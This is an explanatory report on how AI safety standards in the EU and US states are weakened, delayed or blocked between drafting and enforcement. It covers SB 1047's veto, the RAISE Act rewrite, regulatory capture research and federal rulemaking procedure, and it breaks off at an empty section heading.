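# How AI safety standards are delayed, weakened and blocked on the way to enforcement

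## How an AI safety standard becomes enforceable law

An AI safety standard sets out how the developer of an AI model or system must assess, limit or report its risks. Some standards cover particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. Others cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, which a few companies train with very large amounts of computing power. Governments in Europe and the United States have written both kinds, and their requirements for frontier models have become more similar. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes up to June 2026. It found the same four duties for developers in all nine: writing a safety framework (a document on how the developer assesses and limits severe risks), publishing it, assessing models for dangerous capabilities, and taking measures against the risks found.

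A developer can do all of this voluntarily, but it has a legal reason to do so only once a public authority can penalise it for failing to. That takes several steps. A legislature passes a statute. Someone writes the detailed rules that the statute leaves open, such as which tests count and what result is good enough, and someone with the authority to do so approves them. The rules take effect on a start date, after which a regulator can investigate a developer and, if it finds a breach, impose a sanction, usually a fine. Some statutes merge two of these steps or skip one, but if a standard stalls at any of them, developers face no penalty for breaching it.

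### The chain in the European Union

The EU's main AI law, the AI Act, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, which can endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. European standards bodies write these standards at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Under *Article 40*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, if a company follows a published standard, the law presumes that its system meets the matching requirements. This is called the presumption of conformity. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the public authority must then prove that the company does not comply. The wording of a standard is therefore nearly as important as that of the Act.

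The Act regulates general-purpose models separately. It requires developers of the riskiest ones to evaluate them, test them with simulated attacks and report serious incidents. According to *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), a code of practice finalised in July 2025 turned those duties into working procedures. Developers that sign the code may use it to show that they comply.

Start dates in the Act differ from chapter to chapter. Springlex's *Article 113 Entry into force and application* reproduces the version adopted in 2024, which set a general start date of 2 August 2026 but applied the duties on general-purpose models a year earlier. Article 101, which empowers the Commission to fine the providers of those models, kept the general date, so the duties applied for twelve months before the Commission could use that power.

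National authorities supervise most AI systems, but the AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models and certain systems built on them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law of July 2026 usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, set out in more detail how the Office may deal with those systems. The Office can request information, inspect premises, make a company's commitments binding, find a breach and impose fines.

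### The chain in the United States

Congress has passed no general AI safety law, so in the United States safety standards become law mainly through the states. A statute can set the duty itself, so that developers must comply from its effective date. It can also leave the details to an agency, which then publishes a draft rule, takes public comments and issues a final version. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets the duty itself and requires frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks. New York followed with the RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois has since approved a bill, SB 315, that also requires outside evaluation.

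The governor approves a state bill by signing it. Companies or the federal government may then ask a court to strike the law down. If it survives, the state's attorney general usually enforces it and has to bring a civil case to obtain a penalty.

At the federal level, the later steps are missing. According to Mehta, neither the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, nor the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the government, has a mandate to compel incident reports or enforce rules about them. CSIS records that a June 2026 executive order gave the government access to new models before release only where companies volunteer it. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported on 1 December that the sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, the main House bill on frontier models, was still rewriting it. They expected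 that states might move faster than Congress.

### Why developers carry weight at every step

A legislator choosing a threshold, a committee writing a test and an investigator reading a company's files all need to know what the models can do and how the company checks them. The companies hold most of that knowledge. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with AI policy experts about how firms use this advantage. One interviewee said that OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, while other firms still released such data. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to fight "in the technical weeds", and likened this to arguing with the military over its own statistics.

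Governments can look for advice elsewhere, but there are fewer independent experts than there seem to be. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), the large majority of academic computer scientists have at some point worked for a big technology company or accepted funding from one. A company can fund researchers who already agree with it, as one of the interviewees observed, so these ties don't show that money changed anyone's opinion. But the funding helps those researchers' views reach more people than they otherwise would.

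Influencing a standard also takes sustained participation, because it may spend years in committees and consultations. A large company can pay someone to attend all of them. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry employed 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023, and one of their interviewees said 77% of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI that year were with industry. Company representatives may attend without contributing. *Putting collective intelligence to the enforcement of the Digital Services Act* (2023), on the EU's law for online platforms, describes an expert group in which industry representatives listened to the discussion but declined to answer questions from officials or the other experts.

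Finally, developers can threaten to leave or to sue. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued in December 2026 that conflicting state rules could lead some services to withdraw from states where compliance is too hard (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Earlier that year, he warned that an overly restrictive approach "may invite legal challenge".

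These efforts do not always succeed. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the same trade group opposed a broad AI bill in Connecticut at a committee hearing in March 2026 and asked the governor to veto it in May, but he signed it.

### Regulatory capture

Economists and political scientists call the harmful form of this influence regulatory capture, which means steering regulation towards the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public's. The idea goes back to the economist George Stigler, who concluded in 1971 that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson, *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). The argument is that a rule may be worth millions to one company but only a few cents to each member of the public, so the company organises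 and the public does not. Capture does not require bribery. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) notes that it often works through gaps in expertise, officials who move to industry jobs and back, and control over the agenda.

Wei and colleagues turn the idea into a two-part test, drawing on later scholarship that includes Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 review. The policy outcome must go against the public interest, and it must result from industry influence on policymakers through some identifiable mechanism. A bad rule that officials wrote without any help from industry fails the test, as does a good rule that industry lobbied for. The test is hard to apply because people disagree about what the public interest in AI is. The interviewees named fourteen different goals when asked what regulation should aim for.

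The study draws on 17 interviews that the first author conducted online in January and February 2024. One was a group interview, so slightly more than 17 people took part. They came from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States, and none then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed them a list of possible channels of influence, invited additions, and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

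| Channel | What it means | Interviews naming it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies policymakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners, briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through money, jobs and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing only favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Deference to technical expertise or to prominent executives | 7 |
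| Media capture | Influence on press coverage | 7 |
| Procedural obstruction | Deliberately slowing an official process | 1 |

These counts measure what a small group of observers thought important in early 2024. No regulator in the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI, so the experts had seen much lobbying over statutes but almost nothing of the later steps. The low count for procedural obstruction is therefore weak evidence that it is rare. The one person who named it worked at an EU think tank and suspected companies of slowing the bodies that write technical standards. Most of the interviewees did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy.

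*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) counted 249 cases of capture, across 27 patterns, in 100 news articles published around the final AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits. Claims that regulation stifles innovation or amounts to red tape were among the most common. News reports mostly cover what people say in public, so this method will tend to pick up slogans and miss private meetings.

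Scholars also disagree about whether capture makes rules stricter or weaker. In Stigler's classic model, established firms want strict rules because they keep rivals out. Most of the 2024 interviewees instead feared weak rules or none, and only three mentioned firms using regulation against competitors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) agrees that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules that keep rivals out, but warns that a central AI regulator would attract pressure from many other groups whose income AI threatens, including lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry. Dickinson expects large technology firms to shape the rules meant to constrain them, and concludes that legislatures should write fewer rules specific to AI and rely on the general law of injury, contract and fraud. Evidence of industry influence therefore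 does not settle whether the remedy is a stronger standard or no standard.

### Delay, dilution and blocking

It helps to describe what happened to a standard before arguing about who was behind it. A standard is delayed when it reaches a step later than planned with its terms unchanged. It is diluted when its terms change so that it covers less, demands less, has weaker checks, carries a smaller penalty or applies from a later date. It is blocked when it never becomes binding, because someone whose consent is required refuses or because time runs out.

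The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems show how delays in preparing to enforce a law can weaken it. The technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that were to supervise compliance. The European Union gave both delays as reasons for the Digital Omnibus, which it presented as leaving the level of protection unchanged. But the Act's amended timetable, in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, moves the start of the rules for the uses it lists as high-risk from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, leaving the people they protect without them for another sixteen months.

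A lawsuit meant to block a law may likewise end up weakening it. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act. Before any court ruled, the state replaced the Act with a law based on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, says the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The sequence suggests, but does not prove, that the suits caused the rewrite.

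Parties other than developers can also block a standard. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a Utah bill on frontier models passed a state House committee without dissent, then died in the state senate after the White House said it was "categorically opposed". The bill's sponsor plans to reintroduce it, so the block may turn out to be only a delay.

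### Comparing two versions of a standard

A reader can find what changed between a draft and a final text, or between one year's law and the next, by comparing the two versions on five points: who is covered, what they must do, who checks that they do it, what the penalty is for a breach, and when the rules apply.

Take an invented rule on models that could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

| Question | Draft | Final version |
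|---|---|---|
| Whom does it cover? | Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| What must they do? | Test each model before release and withhold it if it fails | Test each model before release, publish a summary, and report any serious incident within 72 hours |
| Who checks? | An independent verifier | The developer's own staff |
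| What does a breach cost? | Up to 2% of yearly worldwide revenue | Up to $1 million |
| When does it apply? | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |

A developer whose largest model took 3 × 10^25 operations is no longer covered, so the other four answers don't matter for it. A developer with a larger model and $10 billion in yearly revenue is still covered, but its maximum fine has fallen from $200 million to $1 million. It may now also release a model that fails the test, and no outsider has to confirm that it ran the test properly. But the duty to report incidents is new, and it would give the regulator information that the draft did not require.

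The comparison gives five answers and no total score, because a total would require deciding how many days of delay equal one lost audit. Carvão and colleagues argue more generally that every method of comparing policies contains value choices, and that users should be able to see and contest them.

Changes may be harder to spot in real texts than in the table because they often involve only a definition or a verb. The Digital Omnibus narrowed the definition of "safety component", which helps determine which systems count as high-risk, to exclude functions meant solely for convenience or efficiency. It also changed companies' duty from ensuring that their staff understood AI to taking measures to support that understanding. But the same law added a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, so one amending act can weaken some parts of a standard and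 strengthen others. The comparison also has to include technical standards and codes, which contain much of the detail, because they can make an Act easier to comply with even when its wording stays the same.

A weakening found this way may still be justified. In the invented case, the lower threshold might have covered firms whose models posed little danger, or there might have been too few qualified verifiers by 2027. Judging whether the change was justified requires evidence about costs and risks, which neither version of the text contains.

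## Passing the statute: amendments, rewrites and governors' vetoes

A safety standard can lose much of its content before it becomes law, a good part of it in committee. In California, a bill has to pass several committees in each house before the full Assembly and Senate vote on it. A committee can ask for amendments before it lets the bill continue, so companies send their objections to committee chairs as well as to the bill's sponsor. The governor can still veto a bill that passes both houses, and a sponsor who expects a veto may give up the contested provisions in advance to save the rest of the bill.

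### SB 1047 in committee

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 was California's first attempt at a safety law for frontier models. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for an April 2024 hearing, describes an early version. Before training a model with more than 10^26 operations, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out certain dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a weapon that causes mass casualties. It had to certify this decision under penalty of perjury. A developer that could not rule out these capabilities needed safeguards, including a way to shut the model down, and could not begin training while an unreasonable risk remained.

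The bill would also have created a regulator, the Frontier Model Division, to review developers' certificates, issue safety standards, accredit outside auditors and advise the state's attorney general on violations. The attorney general could ask a court to stop a developer or make it delete a model. The penalty could reach 10% of the model's development cost, or 30% for a repeat violation.

The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1, and some of the amendments that followed made it stricter. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the committee's changes in June removed an exemption and required developers, from 2028, to obtain a certificate from an accredited auditor before releasing a model. The bill now applied only to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. It required their developers to give "reasonable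 assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which meant mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage from certain attacks or crimes, or comparably grave harm.

Developers and investors objected. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken America's lead in AI. The AI developer Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if legislators made a long list of changes. It asked them to abolish the division, drop the reference to perjury and give developers 15 days instead of 72 hours to report incidents. It also wanted the state to act before harm occurred only if a developer had failed to publish or follow a safety plan, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe.

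Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its own safety policy had taken months to write, and the company found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product launch. A state agency with no experience of building frontier models might therefore write the wrong precautions into law. Anthropic preferred that each company write its own plan and share liability for a catastrophe if a poor plan contributed to it.

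Wiener accepted many of these requests in the amendments of 15 August. Calvin listed the amendments in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill. The final wording is in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which both houses passed at the end of August.

| Question | June 2024 | As passed, August 2024 |
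|---|---|---|
| Who oversees developers? | A new Frontier Model Division | The attorney general and an existing state agency, with a board of nine |
| What must a developer show? | Reasonable assurance that the model poses no unreasonable risk | Reasonable care to avoid such a risk |
| When can the state seek a penalty from a developer? | After any violation | After a violation that causes harm or an imminent risk to public safety |
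| When must outside audits start? | 2028 | 2026 |
| How fast must a developer report an incident? | 72 hours | 72 hours |

The change from assurance to care matters most when a model does something its developer did not foresee. Reasonable care, the usual standard in injury law, means doing what a sensible person would have done in the developer's position. A developer that took every sensible precaution and still misjudged its model could meet that standard, but might not have been able to give the assurance that the June version required.

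Suppose a developer skipped the required tests and released its model, and nobody was harmed. Under the June version, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of millions of dollars. Under the August version, the attorney general would have had to show an imminent risk to get that penalty, but could still have sought an injunction ordering the developer to comply. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* calls the new limit on the attorney general's suits the most significant amendment. It weakened deterrence, but less than a ban on suing before harm occurred would have.

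The August text was stricter in other respects. Audits would start two years earlier, and developers would have to publish redacted versions of their safety plans and audit reports. The bill still prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people thought the amendments weakened the bill but improved its chances in the Assembly.

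The amendments won over only some of the bill's critics. In a letter to the governor on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) placed the bill halfway between the original and the version it had asked for. It thought the benefits now "likely outweigh" the costs but was not certain, and it still worried about the attorney general's injunctions and the agency's binding rules for auditors. Two days earlier, in a letter to the Assembly's speaker, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) had acknowledged the changes but still found "substantial problems" in the bill's basic design.

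### The veto

KQED's *Newsom Vetoes Bill to Create First-in-Nation AI Safety Measures* (2024) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom warned in September that the bill could have "a chilling effect on the industry". The legislature had already passed it, so Wiener could no longer offer amendments in exchange for Newsom's signature. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

Newsom's main reason for the veto was that the bill selected models by their size and cost instead of by the danger they posed. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that small, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill would apply strict rules to a large model even when it did something trivial, but took no account of whether anyone used a model in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence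 about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He accepted state regulation in principle, writing that California could not wait for a catastrophe, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that a California-only law might well be justified.

Wiener replied that he had worked with AI experts and technology companies on the bill, and called the veto a missed opportunity. The bill was more adaptable than Newsom claimed, because from 2027 the state agency would have revised the computing thresholds every year in line with technical developments. But the agency could not have lowered the $100 million cost threshold for newly trained models, so a dangerous model that cost less to train would still have been exempt, as Newsom feared.

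Newsom's objection to selecting models by size carries less weight because he signed SB 53 a year later. That law also starts at 10^26 operations, and it reserves most of its duties for companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. If selecting models by size had been the decisive flaw, he would probably have vetoed SB 53 too. He probably minded a crude threshold less once the duties attached to it were lighter.

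### What SB 53 kept and what it lost

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report on frontier AI from academics and other experts. According to CSIS, the report appeared in June 2025 and recommended transparency, outside evaluations and whistleblower protection. Wiener built his second bill, SB 53, around transparency. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, assess their models for catastrophic risk and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days but within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury. It also protects employees who report dangers to the authorities.

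SB 53 is much weaker than SB 1047 because it leaves out the earlier bill's ban on unreasonably risky releases, the required shutdown capability and the duties on companies that rent out computing power. It is still a gain for California, which had no frontier safety law after the veto.

Legislators also narrowed SB 53 before passing it. In July 2025, they added a duty to hire an outside evaluator, but they removed it before the final vote, so developers now have to disclose only whether they used one. They also dropped a clause requiring the attorney general to report on smaller developers if their models might pose a catastrophic risk. CSIS points out that this clause could have met Newsom's objection to SB 1047. One late change broadened the law by lowering the death threshold for a catastrophe from 100 to 50.

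The San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, found that late amendments also reduced the fines and narrowed the protection for whistleblowers. They changed the rule on stolen model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that a developer must report a theft only if it leads to death or injury. The reporters asked for Wiener's correspondence with industry about the amendments, but he did not respond and legislative officials declined to release it. California's open-records law exempts legislators' letters from disclosure, so outsiders cannot tell who asked for which cut.

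Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and praised it for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. The endorsement is in tension with the company's 2024 letter to Newsom, in which it warned that transparency alone would let companies adopt very weak plans and risk only public disapproval. It recommended adding stronger incentives, such as liability for catastrophes or rules on insurance. Anthropic may have preferred a modest law to none, since it also wrote that AI would advance with or without agreement in Washington.

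### How New York rewrote the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and most of the cuts came after that vote. A New York governor can leave a bill unsigned until the end of the year. She can then send its sponsors a marked-up copy, known as a redline, with the changes she wants. If they agree, she signs the original bill and the legislature passes the changes in the new year as a "chapter amendment". If they refuse, she can veto the bill.

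Governor Kathy Hochul sent her proposed changes in December 2025. People who had seen them told David Dayen of *The American Prospect*, a political magazine, that she had crossed out the whole bill and substituted text much like SB 53. The sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, had ten days to negotiate. Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December, and on 8 January the sponsors introduced the agreed amendment, which was 455 lines long, more than twice the length of the law it replaced.

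The table compares the bill with the amended law on the points that changed most and on the one deadline that stayed the same. It relies mainly on the Public Press, which examined the amendment shortly before the legislature voted on it. CSIS's later account of the final law confirms the 72-hour deadline and the revenue test.

| Question | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
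| Whom does it cover? | Developers whose models pass a training-cost threshold | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million |
| May a developer release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm? | No | The law contains no such ban |
| Which incidents must it report? | Events that signal danger, including any theft of model weights | Mainly events that have already caused death, injury or very large losses |
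| How fast must it report? | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| What is the maximum fine? | $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| When does the law apply? | March 2026 | January 2027 |

The sponsors presented the 72-hour deadline as a victory, and Hochul did concede ground, since her redline had proposed 15 days. They also won a higher fine for repeat violations instead of the flat $1 million she had offered. But the new definition of an incident defeated much of the deadline's purpose.

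If a hacker copied a model's weights on a Monday and the developer found out that day, the June bill would have required the developer to tell the state by Thursday, while there might still be time to stop anyone from using the stolen model. Under the amended law, theft alone does not trigger the deadline. The developer must report before harm occurs only if it judges that the event could kill or injure at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, which may be hard to know while the thief is still unidentified. New York's law now has the same loophole as California's, which Gounardes's spokesman said the original bill was designed to close by making theft itself reportable.

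Earlier versions of the RAISE Act also required outside evaluation and whistleblower protection. CSIS found neither in the final law, which requires developers only to disclose whether they use outside evaluators.

### Lobbying over the rewrite

The wait between June and December gave both sides time to lobby the governor. Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others, campaigned against the bill and against Bores, who was running for Congress. A related group spent over $100,000 on online advertisements and sent New Yorkers text messages warning that the bill would destroy jobs. The investor Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, and the trade group Tech:NYC held fundraisers for Hochul. A Tech:NYC representative told *The New York Times* that her organisation wanted the bill to be more like California's law,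 and the redline then proposed that change.

Gounardes said he had felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the negotiation and confirmed that the governor's office had insisted on California's approach. These accounts nearly meet the test for regulatory capture that Wei and colleagues proposed, because they identify a mechanism and a change that industry had asked for. They do not show that the money changed Hochul's mind. Supporters of the bill raised nearly $250,000 for her at an event Bores co-hosted in October, and some of Dayen's sources suspected she had delayed her decision to get as much as possible from both sides.

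Public opinion seems to have had less influence. The Public Press found that 73 of the 79 letters sent to legislators supported the original bill, and cited polls in which 84% of New Yorkers supported it. Most voters probably never learned that the terms had changed, since the negotiations were private and the sponsors' December announcement did not mention the coming amendment.

### The case for matching laws

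The argument for copying California is serious. A developer that sells one model in every state would prefer to write one safety framework, use one definition of an incident and train its staff in one procedure. If each state chose its own terms, the company would spend money reconciling them that it could have spent on safety. Similar state laws also weaken the complaint by supporters of federal preemption about a "patchwork". CSIS thinks such laws could be a blueprint for a national law, and Hochul's office said New York's approach should be a model for the country.

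The wish for matching laws is a good reason to borrow California's vocabulary, but it doesn't justify the whole rewrite. A shared definition of an incident makes compliance easier, although both states could have used New York's broader one. Lower fines don't simplify compliance, because a company that follows the law pays no fine. New York could have kept its ban on unreasonably risky releases and still used the same forms and deadlines as California, and it ended up with a different deadline anyway.

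Gounardes defended the deal as a practical compromise and said he would try to restore the lost provisions later. He may have had little choice, since refusing the redline would have risked a veto. His position was stronger after the governor signed, because the original act would have taken effect on 19 March 2026 if the legislature had done nothing. His office still treated the amendment as a commitment the legislature had to honour.

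### Why the audit duty survived in Illinois

Illinois kept the independent audit requirement that California and New York had removed. Its SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires frontier developers to undergo these audits annually from 2028.

One likely reason is that the rest of the bill was familiar. According to CSIS, its deadlines for reporting incidents are like California's, and its definition of catastrophe uses the same figure of 50 deaths. Companies already preparing to comply elsewhere could reuse much of that work in Illinois, and legislators could present the audit as one addition to accepted rules. SB 1047 had combined audits with a release ban, a shutdown capability and duties on computing providers, which gave more companies a reason to oppose it.

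The start date probably helped as well. Few firms have experience auditing a frontier developer, and a delay until 2028 gives them time to hire staff and agree on methods. It also gives opponents two legislative sessions to postpone or repeal the duty.

Concern about new models may have made legislators more willing to insist. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. Even the White House, which had opposed state AI laws, then briefly considered reviewing the most capable models before release. But this concern cannot be the whole explanation, because a Michigan bill with a similar audit duty was not close to passing, according to CSIS. All three reasons are inferences from the bill's text and timing, and a record of the negotiations might show another, such as a committed sponsor.

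A government can also promise a safety law and never introduce it. Britain's Labour party pledged in 2024 to regulate the few companies that develop the most powerful models. It won the election that July, but by autumn 2026 its government had not introduced a frontier AI bill in Parliament.

### Signs that a bill is being hollowed out

The most damaging edits can be very short. New York turned early warnings into reports after the fact by adopting only 12 lines of California's text. To catch an edit like this, a reader can take an event that has not yet harmed anyone, such as a theft of weights or a failed safeguard, and check whether each version of the bill requires anyone to act. If only the old version does, the bill has lost its preventive effect, even if the reporting deadline is the same.

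When a bill abolishes a regulator, some of the regulator's tasks may be lost. Calvin named three tasks of the Frontier Model Division that moved to another agency: updating the computing thresholds, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. The division would also have reviewed developers' certificates every year, but his list did not include that task. The August version of SB 1047 still required developers to submit yearly statements to the attorney general, but this requirement achieves little unless someone has the time and expertise to read the statements.

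Renaming a required document can signal a weaker duty. According to Dayen, the original RAISE Act required developers to follow a safety "protocol" with specific contents, while Hochul's redline required a "framework" describing their general approach. A company can satisfy the framework requirement with much vaguer promises, which are harder to break and so harder to enforce.

The timing and form of a change matter too. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists five amended versions of SB 1047 between early June and late August, and a reader could compare each with the one before. A rewrite that replaces the entire text after a private negotiation is far harder to follow. Readers have particular reason to be wary if the sponsors announce a success without mentioning such a rewrite.

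Some cuts make a bill more workable. SB 1047 at first required developers to specify their safety tests before training a model. The August amendments let them record the tests before release instead, because developers often design tests as they learn what a model can do. Developers still had to test the model, keep the results and withhold the model if the risk was unreasonable. Supporters of such an amendment should easily be able to name the practical obstacle it removes. If they can't, or if the cut goes well beyond removing that obstacle, the amendment is more likely to be a concession to the companies the bill was meant to bind.

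## Writing binding rules at an agency

California and New York wrote most of their duties for frontier developers into statute, but Congress often leaves the details to a federal agency. The agency normally sets them through notice-and-comment rulemaking, a procedure Congress created in 1946 that is now in section 553 of title 5 of the US Code. The resulting rule binds developers as a statute would. Anyone can object before the rule becomes binding, and a company that would prefer no rule can use these opportunities to delay it.

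### From proposal to final rule

Suppose Congress tells an agency to make developers test their models for the ability to carry out cyberattacks. The agency publishes a draft rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette. This notice protects companies and the public from rules written in secret. Courts also require the final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, meaning that readers of the proposal could have anticipated it. If the agency later decided to require tests for biological weapons too, it would probably have to publish a second proposal and take comments again. A developer can delay the rule by months if it persuades the agency to make a change large enough to require a new notice.

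A 1993 executive order goes beyond Section 553 by requiring agencies to estimate the costs and benefits of significant rules and send the rules and estimates to the White House for review. The analysis protects companies and their customers from paying for a rule that achieves little. But developers hold much of the cost data, such as how many staff hours a test takes. A company can decline to supply its figures and then attack the agency's estimate as too low. The benefits are even harder to estimate, because nobody has good data on how often an untested model would cause a disaster.

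Anyone may then comment in writing. The 1993 order recommends a comment period of at least 60 days in most cases. Comments protect people the agency forgot to consult and can correct its mistakes. But a trade group can also ask for an extension and file hundreds of pages of technical objections on the last day.

The agency must consider the comments and explain its decision. Section 553 requires only a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose, but courts expect an answer to every significant comment. This stops officials from ignoring people who disagree with them. It also makes staff work through weak objections, because a court could strike down the rule if they leave one unanswered.

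The agency normally has to publish the final rule at least 30 days before it takes effect so that companies can prepare, though many companies ask for much longer. Anyone the rule harms can then sue, usually within six years, and ask the court to suspend the rule during the case. In *Corner Post* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the six years run from the day the rule first harmed the person suing, so a developer founded ten years after a rule can still challenge it. Court review protects people from unlawful rules, but a suspension lets even a company that eventually loses delay complying.

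### How courts review a rule

A court can strike down a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1983. A federal agency had required new cars to have airbags or seat belts that fasten themselves. Car makers planned to use detachable automatic belts in nearly all their cars. The agency concluded that the rule might save few lives and repealed it. State Farm, an insurance company, sued.

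The Court ruled against the agency because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. An agency must examine the relevant data and explain how the facts support its choice. Its rule fails if the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence or is implausible.

Companies often use this test against strict rules, but State Farm used it against a repeal. An agency that wants to weaken an AI standard would likewise need evidence and reasons, and could not simply cite uncertainty about the risks. The test does not guarantee a quick outcome. By 1983 the agency responsible for the car standard had issued about 60 notices on it, and the Court described the standard as "imposed, amended, rescinded, reimposed, and now rescinded again".

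From 1984, courts accepted any reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute by the agency in charge of it. The Supreme Court ended this practice in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still draw on the agency's expertise, and Congress can still expressly leave a choice to the agency.

Legislators who want an agency to settle a technical question therefore have to say so in the statute. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill on frontier models, would require developers to report any "loss of control" of a model, but it neither defines the phrase nor tells the agency to define it. If officials decided that the phrase covered a model that briefly ignored an instruction, a developer could argue that Congress meant something more serious, and a judge would decide which reading was better.

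### How long rules take, and who shapes them

The most cited figure on delay comes from *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. It found that 58 significant standards issued by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) between 1981 and 2010 took an average of more than seven years, ranging from 15 months to 19 years. The GAO blamed extra procedural requirements, changing priorities and the strict review that OSHA's rules face in court. The average excludes any standards that OSHA abandoned.

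Other agencies are often faster. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, used federal rules from 1983 to 2006 to test the claim that procedure has nearly paralysed American rulemaking. It found that agencies still issued many rules fairly quickly. Procedural requirements even seemed to speed rules up, although that effect shrank and could reverse as the requirements accumulated.

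These findings are compatible, because most federal rules are routine and few people fight them. A rule that made a few rich companies change how they test and release their main products would probably resemble a contested workplace standard more closely. Seven years is still a pessimistic guess for AI, because the workplace agency has to hold public hearings on request and meet a stricter standard of evidence than section 553 requires.

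Companies also take part in rulemaking far more than anyone else. Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters studied about 90 federal rules on toxic air pollution in *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011). Before the Environmental Protection Agency published the proposed rules, industry had well over a hundred times as many informal contacts with the agency about them as public interest groups did. Industry also wrote about four-fifths of the later comments, while public interest groups commented on fewer than half of the rules.

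An earlier study by the Yackees, *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), comes closer to measuring influence, which participation alone does not prove. It compared more than 30 proposed rules with their final versions and with nearly 1,700 comments. Final rules tended to move towards what business commenters had asked for, and did not move in the same way towards what other groups wanted. The companies may sometimes have been right, since they knew most about the costs. But an agency that hears mainly from one side will also be persuaded by more of that side's mistakes.

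### The Commerce Department's reporting rule

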